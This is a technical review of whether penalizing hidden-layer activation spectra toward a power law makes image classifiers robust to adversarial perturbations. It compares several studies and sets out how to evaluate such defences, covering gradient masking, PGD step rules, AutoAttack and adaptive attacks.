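The last column gives the weight a readout must put on the ninth component for it to contribute as much to a class score as the first. The ninth component is the relevant one because the means of ten classes span at most nine dimensions.

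Raising α from 1 to 2 lowers the typical derivative by about a quarter, raising it to 3 lowers the derivative by another 5%, and going from 3 to 5 lowers it by less than 2%. Nearly all the available smoothness is gained by α = 3, while the weights needed to read out the finer components keep growing. An optimum between 2 and 3 is roughly what one would expect if robustness depended on both smoothness and the size of these weights. However, this explanation was devised after the fact, and it assumes that the leading components follow the same power law as the rest. The slope penalty doesn't guarantee this if the leading components fall outside the fitted range.

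The comparison between datasets fits less well. With d = 20, which is closer to the estimates for CIFAR-10, raising α from 1 to 3 lowers the typical derivative by only 15%, compared with 29% for d = 10. The exponent should therefore matter less for robustness on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The convolutional networks showed the opposite, favoring an exponent of about 3 on CIFAR-10 but having no clear peak on MNIST. The border 1 + 2/d is also lower for CIFAR-10, so it doesn't explain why the more complex images would need a steeper spectrum.

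### Few features for a narrow task

Gerum and colleagues suggest that the brain and their networks differ because they are used for different things. An animal uses its visual cortex for many kinds of image and many tasks, so it benefits from a high-dimensional code. A network that only sorts digits into ten classes may do better with a few relevant features, which means a large α. They call this explanation speculative.

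This explanation accounts well for the dense networks. It also fits the clean accuracy results on CIFAR-10, where low exponents worked better and photographs of animals and vehicles require more features than digits do. It doesn't explain why robustness on the same photographs was best at an exponent of about 3, unless the features that help accuracy are also those that attacks exploit. A direct test would be to train one architecture on two, five and ten classes of the same dataset, or on several tasks at once, and check whether the best exponent falls as the number of classes or tasks grows.

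Gerum and colleagues contrast their penalty with other brain-inspired methods that train a network to reproduce recorded neural responses. To predict those responses, a network has to keep whatever image information the neurons carry, even if it is useless for classification. The penalty only pushes the network toward a target exponent, so it needs no recordings and is easy to apply to any task. But a network can match the cortical exponent while encoding quite different information.

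### An exponent that accompanies good performance

The other explanation is that an exponent near 1 may accompany good performance without causing it. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) provide the main evidence for a link in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*. Without adding a penalty, they computed α for the intermediate layers of networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a linear readout from each layer on a new dataset, STL-10. Accuracy rose as α approached 1 from either side. The correlation between α and accuracy was −0.92 among layers with α above 1 and 0.49 among layers with α below 1.

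This is compatible with the sweep, because the layers they compared also differ in depth. The deepest layers had exponents nearest to 1, and they were also the most accurate, as expected in networks trained to recognize objects. Depth could produce the whole correlation even if the exponent had no effect. The pattern also did not hold for some networks when the new task was recognizing indoor scenes. Arputharaj and colleagues later compared several such measures on 260 vision models and six datasets. The intrinsic dimension of the activations predicted accuracy most reliably, and the reliability of every measure, including α, depended on the architecture and the training objective.

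Ghosh and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer α = 1, but it concerns prediction on new data, not smoothness under attack. In linear regression with infinitely many features, a model that fits noisy training data exactly can still predict well on new data only if the spectrum is close to 1/n. They acknowledge that the condition is looser when the number of features is finite. They also measured robustness differently, by testing how well networks tolerated wrong labels during fine-tuning, and did not attack any images.

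A sweep is better evidence about cause than a correlation across existing networks, because the experimenter sets the exponent. The results of Gerum and colleagues should therefore count for more in choosing a target exponent for a penalty, even though their networks were much smaller.

### Clean accuracy against robustness

Holzhausen and colleagues describe accuracy and robustness as conflicting aims, and say the input's dimension determines the exponent that best balances them. The CIFAR-10 network fits the claim that the aims conflict, but in the dense MNIST networks the same exponents improved both accuracy and robustness.

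A result from linear regression suggests how both can happen. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) analyses features with a power-law spectrum and a target that depends on each component to a different degree. A "source exponent" describes how smooth the target is. A model can be both accurate and robust when this exponent is above 1, but at 1 or below, a more accurate model has to be less robust. Digits may be close to the first case, since their coarse shape nearly determines the class, and photographs to the second. This is only an analogy, because nobody has measured a source exponent for these networks, but it implies that no activation exponent can be best in general, since the outcome also depends on which components carry information about the class.

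Slow learning may add to the conflict. For linear regression on features with a power-law spectrum, Ghosh and colleagues show that the time gradient descent needs to fit the training data grows like N^α, where N is the number of training examples. The finest components take longest because they have the least variance. A network that can classify digits from coarse components is barely affected, but one that needs fine detail to tell a cat from a dog would still be learning when training stops. If so, longer training or a higher learning rate would recover part of the clean accuracy lost at high exponents on CIFAR-10.

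Gerum and colleagues conclude that the exponent should be tuned to the measure that matters to the user. For a classifier like their CIFAR-10 network, a user would start with a low target exponent for clean accuracy or one near 3 for robustness. Either way, the user needs to choose the exponent on a validation set separate from the test images, with an attack as strong as the one in the final test.

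## A test on natural images that found no gain

The gain on handwritten digits did not carry over to photographs. In *Exploring Biologically Inspired Mechanisms of Adversarial Robustness*, Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues (2024) trained a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 with the ratio penalty. The penalized network was about as easy to fool with FGSM and PGD as the unregularized one, and it was less robust to random noise. The group had expected a gain and states that it did not reproduce the 2020 result.

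### Five versions of one network

All five networks in the study compute class scores from a flattened image x in the same way:

y = A · ReLU(Wx)ⁿ + b

The matrix W feeds the hidden layer, whose units set negative inputs to zero and raise positive ones to the power n. The matrix A is a linear readout. The networks differ in how they learn W:

- The unregularized network uses backpropagation on the classification loss alone.
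- The L2 network adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights.
- The Jacobian-regularized network adds a penalty on the squared entries of the hidden layer's Jacobian, which it estimates from three random projections.
- The spectrally penalized network adds the ratio penalty with a target of α = 1.
- The hybrid network learns W with a local rule by Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield, which uses no labels. Only the readout learns from labels, by backpropagation.

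The Jacobian baseline here penalizes the hidden layer's derivatives, whereas the 2020 baseline from Nassar and colleagues penalized the gradient of the loss. The new penalty keeps constraining the hidden layer throughout training but does not limit the readout.

### Relative accuracy and critical distance

The group tested each network only on the images it classified correctly before any perturbation. Every network therefore starts at 100%, and its relative accuracy at a given ε is the share of those images it still classifies correctly. This avoids the problem in the 2022 sweep, which counted ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

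It also means that each network is tested on a different set of images. A less accurate network is tested only on images that are easier to classify, which may also be easier to defend against attack. Testing all five networks on the images they all classify correctly would remove any such advantage.

The other measure is the critical distance, the Euclidean length of the perturbation at which an image is first misclassified. The group compared median critical distances. Euclidean length allows comparison across perturbation types, whereas ε has two meanings in the study. For FGSM and PGD, ε limits the change to each pixel value, while for random noise it is the length of the whole perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise of length 1 changes a typical value by only 0.018.

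Critical distances also varied more from image to image in the more robust networks, which resisted attacks far better on some images than on others. The fragile networks failed at similar distances on most images. A network with a high median critical distance can therefore still be easy to attack on some images.

### Results

The paper shows its results as curves and scatter plots, and its text gives the order of the networks without accuracies:

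| Network | Robustness under FGSM and PGD | Clean accuracy | Spectrum on CIFAR-10 | Size of hidden Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (local rule) | Highest | One of the two lowest | Power law | Low |
| L2 penalty | Second | Reduced | No power law, steeper than with Jacobian regularization | Lowest |
| Jacobian regularization | Third | Close to unregularized | No power law, steeper than unregularized | Low |
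| Unregularized | Lowest, with the spectral penalty | Highest | No power law | Highest |
| Spectral penalty | Lowest, with unregularized | One of the two lowest | Power law | Intermediate |

The paper is inconsistent about which network had the lowest clean accuracy. It calls the hybrid the least accurate but also states that the spectral penalty gave the worst accuracy and robustness. Either way, the spectral penalty had the worst combination of the two, since it reduced accuracy without improving robustness. Among the other four networks, robustness rose as accuracy fell, with the unregularized network the most accurate and the hybrid the most robust. Jacobian regularization had the best tradeoff because it added robustness with little loss of accuracy.

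The top three networks kept their places under random noise, but the spectrally penalized network fell below the unregularized one. A flaw in the attack can't easily explain this, and it reverses the 2020 result, in which the spectral penalty did best relative to Jacobian regularization under noise.

The paper describes the variation between images but not between training runs, so small differences in rank could be due to chance. It also describes no search over the penalty strength β like the one in 2020. A better β might have narrowed the gap in accuracy, but matching the 2020 gain would require a much larger improvement.

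### A hidden layer that looks untrained

The penalty did change the spectrum. On CIFAR-10 images, the penalized layer's spectrum followed a power law well, while the unregularized layer's spectrum was not straight on a log-log plot and changed with the layer's size. A true power law keeps its shape at any size because replacing n with a·n multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, a^(-α).

The penalized layer still missed its target exponent. The group estimated the error in α by fitting a line to the spectrum of white noise, whose true exponent is 0, and measuring how far the fitted exponent was from 0.

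Before training, when its weights were still random, the hybrid's hidden layer already had a scale-free spectrum on CIFAR-10 and a flat one on white noise. The penalized layer showed the same two spectra after training, a resemblance that Holzhausen and colleagues note. A scale-free spectrum on natural images therefore doesn't show that a layer has learned a useful code.

The resemblance may explain the failure. If random weights already give a spectrum close to the target, the penalty is low at the start of training and rises when the weights move toward useful features. The penalty may therefore have kept the hidden layer near its starting point, so that most of the learning happened in the readout. That would explain the poor accuracy, and it might also explain the smaller Jacobian if training normally makes the weights grow.

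Nobody has tested this. The test would take little compute, because it only requires freezing W at its random starting values and training the readout. If the frozen network matches the penalized one in accuracy and robustness, the penalty mainly prevented learning.

### A smaller Jacobian without more robustness

The spectral penalty made the hidden layer's Jacobian smaller on the plane that Holzhausen and colleagues mapped, but its values still changed abruptly from point to point, while in the hybrid they changed gradually. They suggest that the penalized layer maps images onto a more strongly folded surface. A small derivative at an image would then offer little protection, because a slightly larger change to the image could reach a steep part of the fold.

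The difference in size may be less meaningful than it looks. Halving W divides the hidden activations and their Jacobian by 2ⁿ, and multiplying A by 2ⁿ then restores the class scores exactly. So for n = 4, two networks with identical predictions can have hidden Jacobians that differ by a factor of 16. Comparing the derivatives of the class scores, relative to the margin between classes, would avoid this problem.

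A map of the predicted classes on the same plane does not depend on how the network divides its scale between W and A. The penalized network had fairly large regions of a single class, but its confidence changed steeply close to the original image. The steep change fits the network's poor robustness, though the evidence comes from one image. A random plane also misses almost all of an attack, because it contains on average only 2/3,072 of the squared length of any given direction.

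### How an L2 penalty limits the Jacobian

The L2 penalty protected the network better than the spectral penalty did, although it ignores both the images and the spectrum. The explanation lies in the form of the hidden layer. Write z = Wx for the inputs to the units and σ for the activation function. The derivative of unit i with respect to pixel j is

J_ij = σ′(z_i) · W_ij

Squaring and adding up all entries gives

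‖J‖² = Σ_i σ′(z_i)² · (Σ_j W_ij²) ≤ [Σ_i σ′(z_i)²] · [Σ_ij W_ij²]

The inequality holds because multiplying out the right-hand side produces every term on the left plus other nonnegative terms. An L2 penalty directly reduces the last factor. As long as the slopes σ′ stay bounded, smaller weights force a smaller Jacobian.

The bound is loose. In a layer of N units with equal slopes and equally large weights, the right-hand side is N times the left. A plain rectifier has a tighter bound. Its slope is never more than 1, so ‖J‖ can't exceed ‖W‖ at any image.

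The units in this study are steeper. Their slope is n · z_i^(n−1) for positive inputs, which has no upper limit, so Holzhausen and colleagues claim the bound only in regions where the slopes are bounded. But pixel values have a limited range, and this limits z_i too. If W_i is the vector of weights into unit i, the length of that unit's gradient is at most

n · ‖x‖^(n−1) · ‖W_i‖ⁿ

This limit scales with the weights to the power n, so a steep activation function makes weight penalties more effective. For n = 4, shrinking all weights by 10% lowers the limit by 34%.

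Jacobian regularization works on the derivatives at the training images, while the L2 penalty limits the weights and so affects the network's response to all inputs. As the group expected, the two had similar effects on the spectrum. Both made it steeper than in the unregularized network and left a small bump at high ranks. The L2 penalty produced the steeper spectrum and the more robust network. This matches the 2022 sweep, where dense networks did best with exponents above 1, though the weight penalties changed much more about the networks than the exponent.

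### A local rule that produces a power law

The hybrid network had what the spectral penalty was supposed to deliver, a power law together with robustness. Krotov and Hopfield's rule is local, meaning that each unit's weights change according to its own activity, its inputs and its rank among the other units, with no error signal from the output. For a set of images, the weight from pixel j to unit i changes in proportion to the average of

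g(h_i) · (x_j − h_i S_ij)

Here h_i is the input to unit i, and S_ij is the underlying weight from which the rule computes W_ij. The factor g is 1 for the most active unit, which moves that unit's weights toward the image. It is negative for the k-th most active unit, whose weights move away from the image, and 0 for all others. The subtracted term keeps the weights from growing without limit.

After training, the hidden layer's activation spectrum followed a power law up to about rank 800. The spectrum also followed a power law when the input was white noise, so the layer's weights damp some directions of pixel space regardless of the input image. The spectrally penalized layer had not learned this damping.

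The robustness may come from these bounded weights rather than the power law. The group attributes part of the hybrid's robustness to the bounded weights. All three robust networks had a small hidden Jacobian, but only one of them, the hybrid, had a power law. The spectrally penalized network had a power law but was not robust.

The hybrid's clean spectrum is partly due to processing after training. Some units had not converged, and their weights looked like noise. In the first version of the study, Holzhausen and colleagues removed the units whose weights had a variance above 0.0015. Accuracy stayed the same, and a drop after the first two eigenvalues disappeared from the white-noise spectrum. The spectra looked roughly straight before the removal, but the group chose the pruned network partly because its power law was cleaner. The revised version sets the threshold automatically by fitting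 a mixture of distributions to the variances.

The hybrid's low accuracy may be due more to its simple architecture than to the learning rule. Grinberg, Hopfield and Krotov (2019), in *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis*, used the same rule to learn convolutional filters from CIFAR-10 and reported good accuracy for shallow networks. The filters resembled the responses of neurons in primate V1. Testing the convolutional version's robustness and measuring its spectrum would show whether the power law still holds when accuracy improves.

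### Training layer by layer with class distances

*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* offers a second case in which local training gave both decaying spectra and robustness. Its method, GAL, trains three tanh layers of 1,000 units one after another and freezes each layer before starting the next. The loss for a layer has two parts. One is the classification loss of a fixed random readout. The other is

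|D_between / D_within − r|

where the two D's are the mean squared distances between activations from different classes and from the same class. The target r is slightly above 1. GAL therefore uses labels, unlike Krotov and Hopfield's rule.

For ten equally large classes and r = 1.1, the target attributes only about 8% of the layer's variance to differences between class means, and the rest to variation within classes. GAL sets this share directly, whereas the ratio penalty doesn't control the first nine eigenvalues, which account for much of the separation between classes.

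On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, GAL was nearly as accurate as backpropagation and lost less accuracy under FGSM attacks and Gaussian noise, averaged over ten runs. Deeper layers were more robust. GAL's broken power laws are not a single 1/n decay either. Scrambling the images' spatial structure changed the bend in these power laws, even when the pixel statistics stayed the same.

The evidence for robustness is weaker than in the study by Holzhausen and colleagues, because FGSM was the only gradient attack in the main comparison. Both studies show that decaying spectra can arise from methods that don't explicitly use eigenvalues. It is therefore plausible that the spectrum is often a by-product of robust training, and there is little reason to expect that imposing the spectrum alone would protect a network.

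### Differences between the three studies

The conflict with the 2020 result remains. The closest comparison is with the one-layer network of Nassar and colleagues, which did become more robust, so depth can't explain the difference. The studies differ in many other ways:

| | Nassar and colleagues | Gerum and colleagues | Holzhausen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | MNIST | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
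| Target exponent | 1 | 0.6 to 5 | 1 |
| Hidden layers | One or three | One or three in the dense networks | One |
| Activation function | Sigmoid in the one-layer network | tanh | Rectifier raised to a power |
| Batch normalization | One-layer network only | None described | None |
| Batch size and hidden width | 3,000 for 2,000 units | 2,500 for 2,000 units | 1,000 for more than 800 units |
| PGD | 40 steps of 0.01 | ε fixed for each network, from 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 steps of ε/10 |
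| Measure | Accuracy at each ε | Accuracy at a fixed ε | Relative accuracy and median critical distance |

The batch size in the 2024 study was almost certainly too small for the penalty. Nassar and colleagues require at least 1.5 images per hidden unit, so a batch of 1,000 is enough for at most 666 units. The paper doesn't state the hidden layer's width, but it describes the hybrid's spectrum beyond rank 800, so the layer had more than 800 units and needed a batch of more than 1,200. If the layer had more than 1,000 units, the batch contained fewer images than the layer had units.

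How much harm this did depends on whether the modified regularizer still uses stored eigenvectors, which make small batches less of a problem. That is unclear from the readme that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. If the regularizer decomposes each mini-batch instead, a layer of 2,000 units would have 1,001 eigenvalues of exactly zero. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so stored eigenvectors would have to last for 50 weight updates per epoch, compared with 20 in the 2020 one-layer experiment.

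The activation function makes variance estimates from small batches less reliable. If the inputs to a hidden unit are normally distributed around zero, a batch of 1,000 estimates the unit's variance with a typical error of 7% for a plain rectifier, 16% for n = 2 and 62% for n = 4. The error grows with n because a few images with very large activations dominate the estimate. Components that combine many units should have smaller errors. Because the ratio penalty is asymmetric, this noise shifts the spectrum away from its target.

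These problems could explain why the exponent missed its target. They explain the lack of a robustness gain less well, because the penalized layer's spectrum still ended up close to a power law. If a 1/n spectrum protects a network, an approximate one should have helped a little.

The change of dataset is a more plausible explanation. Paquette and colleagues measured the spectrum of the CIFAR-10 images as already steeper than 1/n, so a layer has to amplify their finer components to reach α = 1. In the 2022 sweep, a much steeper spectrum also gave better robustness on these images. The two later studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest, since both indicate that 1/n decays too slowly for a robust classifier of these images. On this reading, the one-layer network's gain in 2020 is the result that needs explaining.

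The 2020 gain may depend on the sigmoid units and batch normalization, which together limit the scale of the layer. The 2024 network used rectified units without such a limit, so it could meet the spectral target at any scale. Sigmoid units can also saturate, which leaves an attack with tiny gradients. If this happened in 2020, part of the gain might reflect a weakened attack rather than a more robust network.

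The choice of measure probably matters less. Relative accuracy could reverse the ranking of two networks that differ in clean accuracy, but the 2024 penalized network also showed no gain in median critical distance.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Swapping the datasets would test the main candidates. The 2020 network, with sigmoid units and batch normalization, would train on CIFAR-10, and the 2024 network would train on MNIST. Together with repeats of the two original experiments, this gives four combinations of network and dataset, each trained with and without the penalty. Five random seeds for each make 40 training runs, all with a single hidden layer. Using 2,000 units and batches of 3,000 throughout would satisfy the batch-size rule, and scoring every network with the same attacks and both measures would also remove the differences in evaluation.

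If the penalty helps both networks on MNIST and neither on CIFAR-10, the difference comes from the images. If it helps only the 2020 network, on both datasets, the cause is the activation function or batch normalization, and removing batch normalization would show which. If the gain disappears even in the repeat of the 2020 experiment, that would suggest it came from the original attack or batch size. Adding targets of 2 and 3 for the CIFAR-10 networks would then show whether the penalty fails on photographs in general or only when the target is 1/n.

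## Were the attacks strong enough?

An attack shows that a network is fragile when it finds an altered image that changes the label, but it can fail to find such an image even when one exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on true robustness, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

All three studies of the spectral penalty used FGSM and PGD, which both use the gradient of the classification loss to change the image. If that gradient is tiny or misleading, these attacks can fail even though a small change to the image would fool the network. This problem, called gradient masking, can arise as a side effect of training.

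### How a network can defeat a gradient attack

Saturated units can shrink the gradient without making a network harder to attack. For example, a sigmoid unit with 784 weights of size 0.036 and a total input of 2 outputs 0.88. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can shift that input by up to 2.8, enough to push the unit past its midpoint. Multiplying the weights and the bias by ten raises the input to 20 and the largest shift to 28, so the same change to the image still pushes the unit past its midpoint. But the derivative of the output with respect to a pixel becomes about five million times smaller.

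In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid output rounds to exactly 1 once the input exceeds about 17. The computed slope is then exactly zero, so the masking is complete. If every unit is in this state, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, because it moves each pixel by the sign of the gradient, which is zero. Starting from a random point within the permitted range doesn't help, because random pixel changes mostly cancel and would typically move this unit's input by only about 0.6.

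Confident predictions have a similar effect. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 and the only other class 0.001. Multiplying both logits by three doesn't change any prediction, but it reduces the other class's probability to one in a billion and shrinks the loss gradient by a factor of more than 300,000. FGSM still works as long as the computer can represent the gradient's sign, but an attack whose step depends on the gradient's size hardly changes the input.

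An attack can also fail because it takes too few steps, or steps that are too small, to reach the edge of the permitted range. This inflates the measured robustness just as gradient masking does, though it isn't strictly masking, since the gradients may still be informative.

### Warning signs from earlier defences

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made the problem widely known in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed signs that should make an experimenter suspicious:

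- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attack has no limit on the perturbation.
- A larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful.

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Its central advice is to use adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the particular defence.

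Florian Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. They contacted the researchers behind each defence before submitting the paper, and all but one group acknowledged that the attacks were effective. The remaining group did not reply. These broken defences are the reason to ask for more than FGSM and PGD, even when a study shows no sign of a problem.

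### The published settings

| | Nassar and colleagues | Gerum and colleagues | Holzhausen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD step as printed | Raw gradient | Raw gradient | Sign of the gradient |
| Step size | 0.01 | 0.01 | ε/10 |
| Number of steps | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Random restarts | None described | None described | None; starts at the clean image |
| Loss that the attack raises | Classification loss | Classification loss | Classification loss |
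| Black-box attack | None described | None described | None described |
| Test without gradients | White noise | None described | Random directions |

A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients can't weaken it. The noise tests don't use gradients either, but they don't search for perturbations that cause errors.

The 2020 attacks could also have been too strong if they didn't clip the altered images to the valid pixel range. The printed formulas limit the change to each pixel but don't include this step, whereas Gerum and colleagues clip the FGSM images to values between 0 and 1. Most of an MNIST image is black, and without clipping an attack can push black pixels below zero, which no real image allows. A reviewer asked Nassar and colleagues to state whether pixels ran from 0 to 1, since the meaning of ε depends on the range.

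### Steps along the raw gradient

The audit's most serious question is about the PGD formula in the 2020 and 2022 papers. Each step changes the image by 0.01 times the gradient, rather than 0.01 times its sign. If a pixel's gradient is 0.001, one step changes that pixel by 0.00001, and forty such steps change it by 0.0004. That is a tenth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file and 1/125 of the change allowed at ε = 0.05. A signed step would change the pixel by 0.01 each time and reach that limit after five steps.

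Forty raw-gradient steps with a step size of 0.01 move a pixel by 0.4 times its average gradient. A pixel therefore changes by the full ε only if its average gradient is at least 2.5ε, which is 0.125 for ε = 0.05.

Gradients usually grow as an attack makes progress, and the following example accounts for this. Suppose the correct class has one rival, and its score lead over that rival changes at a rate of 1 with respect to each of 784 pixels. At 99.9% confidence, each pixel then has a loss gradient of 0.001. Forty raw-gradient steps lower the confidence only to about 99.85%, and the attack would need about 130 steps to flip the label. FGSM flips it with ε = 0.009, so the network is extremely fragile even though the iterative attack fails.

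The size of the error depends on how steep the network is. The table gives the highest confidence that each attack can overturn in the same model at ε = 0.05:

| Change in lead per unit change in one pixel | FGSM or signed PGD | Forty raw-gradient steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 99.999% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | Above 99.999% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 75% |

Raising ε wouldn't change the last column, because none of its pixel changes reach the limit. The raw-gradient attack also weakens faster than the signed attack as the network becomes smoother. For a given step size, a signed step changes the lead in proportion to the sum of the absolute slopes, while a raw-gradient step changes it in proportion to the sum of their squares. Halving every slope halves the effect of a signed step but, at the same confidence, quarters that of a raw-gradient step. The raw-gradient attack therefore exaggerates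 the advantage of any network with smaller gradients.

Jacobian regularization would gain the most from this flaw, because the penalty Nassar and colleagues give for it acts directly on the loss gradient. Its lead over the spectral penalty under PGD is therefore uncertain. It also led under FGSM, where the size of the gradient doesn't matter, so the ranking doesn't depend on the step rule. An iterative attack without the flaw could still narrow the gap, because penalizing the loss gradient limits the slope in only one direction at each image, and an attack that recomputes its direction may find a steeper one.

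The bias in the spectral penalty's published gain could be in either direction. If the penalty kept the network less confident than the unregularized one, its loss gradients would be larger and raw-gradient steps would be more effective against it, so the published gain would be too small. If the penalty instead caused units to saturate, the published gain would be too large.

Gerum and colleagues found that strong regularization improved their convolutional MNIST network's accuracy under PGD but not under FGSM. A genuine gain would normally appear under both attacks. The result fits the suspicion that the penalty only shrank the gradients, which would help only against attacks whose steps depend on gradient size. Their main finding is safer, because dense networks did better with steep spectra under both attacks and at several values of ε.

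The experiments may not have used raw-gradient steps, since formulas in papers often simplify what the code does and most PGD implementations take the sign of the gradient. Checking the line that updates the perturbation in each project's public repository would settle the question. Until someone does, the FGSM results from 2020 and 2022 deserve more weight than the PGD results, although PGD results usually deserve more.

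### Ten steps of ε/10

Holzhausen and colleagues print the signed version, so small gradients don't slow their attack. Its weakness is the short path. Ten steps of ε/10 add up to exactly ε, so a pixel reaches the edge of the permitted range only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If the sign differs in one step, the pixel ends at 0.8ε, and if it differs in three, at 0.4ε. PGD's projection step has no effect here, because no path can leave the permitted range. A more usual choice, such as forty steps of ε/4, lets a pixel cross from one edge to the other in eight steps and leaves 32 more to refine the result.

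PGD nevertheless did more damage than FGSM in the 2024 experiments, and FGSM did more than random perturbations, as expected. Masked gradients often change this order.

Using a short attack also does little to weaken a negative result. The errors it found in the spectrally penalized network are real, and a better attack could only find more. A better attack would reveal a hidden benefit of the penalty only if it found many more new errors in the unregularized network than in the penalized one. Nothing in the experiments suggests that it would, and the penalized network was also more sensitive to random perturbations.

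The ranking of the other networks is less certain. In all of them, including the hybrid, a hidden unit with a negative input has a slope of exactly zero. Raising the rectifier to a power also flattens it just above zero, so with n = 4, a unit with an input of 0.1 has a slope of only 0.004. A gradient attack can therefore miss units that a slightly larger change would switch on. The hybrid also came first under random perturbations, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain its whole lead, but it may explain part of it.

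### The case against masking in the 2020 networks

A reviewer of the paper by Nassar and colleagues judged gradient masking unlikely because accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation grew and the sensitivity maps had visible structure.

The fall in accuracy to zero is the stronger of the two pieces of evidence. If the gradients had been exactly zero on many images, FGSM would have left those images unchanged and still correctly classified, so the curves rule out complete masking. They also count against the worst version of the raw-gradient problem. In the linear example, forty raw-gradient steps can't change the classification of an image above a certain confidence, however large ε becomes, so accuracy would have levelled off above zero. Either the code took signed steps or the gradients were large enough for the attack to work without them.

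A sound evaluation must reach zero accuracy at large ε, but many unsound ones do too. This result therefore doesn't rule out partial gradient masking at small and moderate ε, where the claimed gain lies. An attack can miss an error at ε = 0.05, find another at ε = 0.2, and still reduce accuracy to zero at larger ε. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so even a very robust classifier must fail on most images.

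The same reviewer noticed that the curve for Jacobian regularization was an exception. It stayed high and never reached zero, so the reviewer asked for larger perturbations to confirm that it would. One would expect this pattern if small loss gradients weakened the attack, but it could also mean that the plotted range was too short. The reviewer also suggested plotting FGSM and PGD on the same axes to check that PGD was more damaging at every ε, but the published paper shows them in separate panels.

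The sensitivity maps are weaker evidence. A structured map suggests that the hidden layer passes on meaningful gradients, but the maps omit the readout and the loss, where overconfidence masks gradients. A map can also have a clear pattern even when the gradients are tiny.

The white-noise results are also evidence against gradient masking. Nassar and colleagues found that dense and convolutional networks with the penalty on every layer kept more accuracy under noise than unregularized ones. Masking can't produce that gain, so a real gain under attack is more plausible, although the noise tests don't measure it.

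These observations make severe gradient masking unlikely in the networks with the spectral penalty, but they don't show how much of the robustness gain would remain under a better search for adversarial examples.

### Can a steep spectrum come from saturation?

Masking could occur in the 2022 sweep in a way that neither the zero-accuracy check nor the noise tests from 2020 address. The sweep's tanh units saturate at −1 and 1. If each unit saturates at the same extreme for all images of a given digit, the layer has only ten patterns of activity, one for each class, so at most nine eigenvalues differ from zero and the spectrum falls very steeply. The units' slopes are then also close to zero at every image.

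A network could therefore approach a high target exponent by saturating, which would weaken gradient attacks as the exponent rose. This is a hypothesis, and the low learning rate makes it less likely because saturation usually requires large weights. An easy check would be to count the activations with absolute value above 0.99, where the slope of tanh is below 0.02. If their share rises with the target exponent, weaker attacks may explain part of the preference for exponents of 2 to 3; otherwise, the result becomes more credible.

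### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is the usual way to avoid badly chosen attack settings. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that alters random square patches and keeps each change that brings the model closer to misclassifying the image.

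One of the PGD versions replaces the classification loss with a ratio of class scores. For a correctly classified image, it lowers

(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network can't weaken this attack by becoming more confident. The ratio doesn't solve the problem of saturated hidden units, but Square Attack can still make progress there if its patches are large enough to change the output.

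None of the three studies used AutoAttack or an attack designed for the spectral penalty, and no later study appears to have tested a 1/n penalty against either. It is therefore unknown whether the gains would hold against these attacks.

An adaptive attack should be fairly simple to build in this case. The defences that are hardest to evaluate add random noise, transform the image or try to detect attacks when the network is in use. The spectral penalty acts only during training and leaves behind an ordinary network that an attacker can differentiate. The adaptation would mainly have to deal with three things:

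- **Saturation.** The attack can use a gentler activation function when it computes gradients and the real one when it checks the label. In the earlier example, dividing the unit's input by ten restores a useful slope.
- **The hidden representation.** The attack can ignore the loss and move the hidden activations toward those of an image from another class. Weighting each component by how strongly the readout uses it would target low-variance directions that the penalty has made small and the readout has amplified again.
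- **Batch statistics.** An attack has to hold the statistics of batch normalization and whitening fixed, or altering one image will change the predictions for the others.

### A sufficient evaluation

An evaluation can start with cheap checks, which often reveal a problem before the expensive attacks begin:

1. Fix the rules. Scale pixels from 0 to 1, clip every altered image to that range, and freeze all batch statistics. Train the penalized network and each baseline with at least five random seeds, and choose β and the target exponent on separate validation images.
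2. Inspect the gradients. For every network, report the typical size of a gradient entry, the share of images whose gradient is exactly zero and the share of saturated units. Repeat the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic to see whether rounding causes the zeros.
3. Run signed PGD with 100 steps of ε/4 and ten random restarts, once with the classification loss and once with the difference between the two highest class scores. Double the number of steps. If accuracy falls noticeably, the search was too short.
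4. Plot FGSM, PGD and random search on the same axes, up to ε = 0.5. PGD should do the most damage at every ε. At ε = 0.5 the grey image limits any MNIST classifier to about 11%, the share of the most common digit, so a higher score proves that the attack is failing.
5. Run the full AutoAttack suite at a few values of ε chosen in advance.
6. Attack each network with images made for the others. If images made for the unregularized network fool the penalized one more often than its own PGD images do, the penalized network's gradients are misleading.
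7. Run the adaptive attack, and give the baselines an equally careful one.
8. Count an image as robust only if it survives everything. Report the result for each seed, along with clean accuracy.

Step 3 requires about 20 million gradient computations for 10,000 test images, but a graphics card can do them in minutes for a network with a single hidden layer of 2,000 units.

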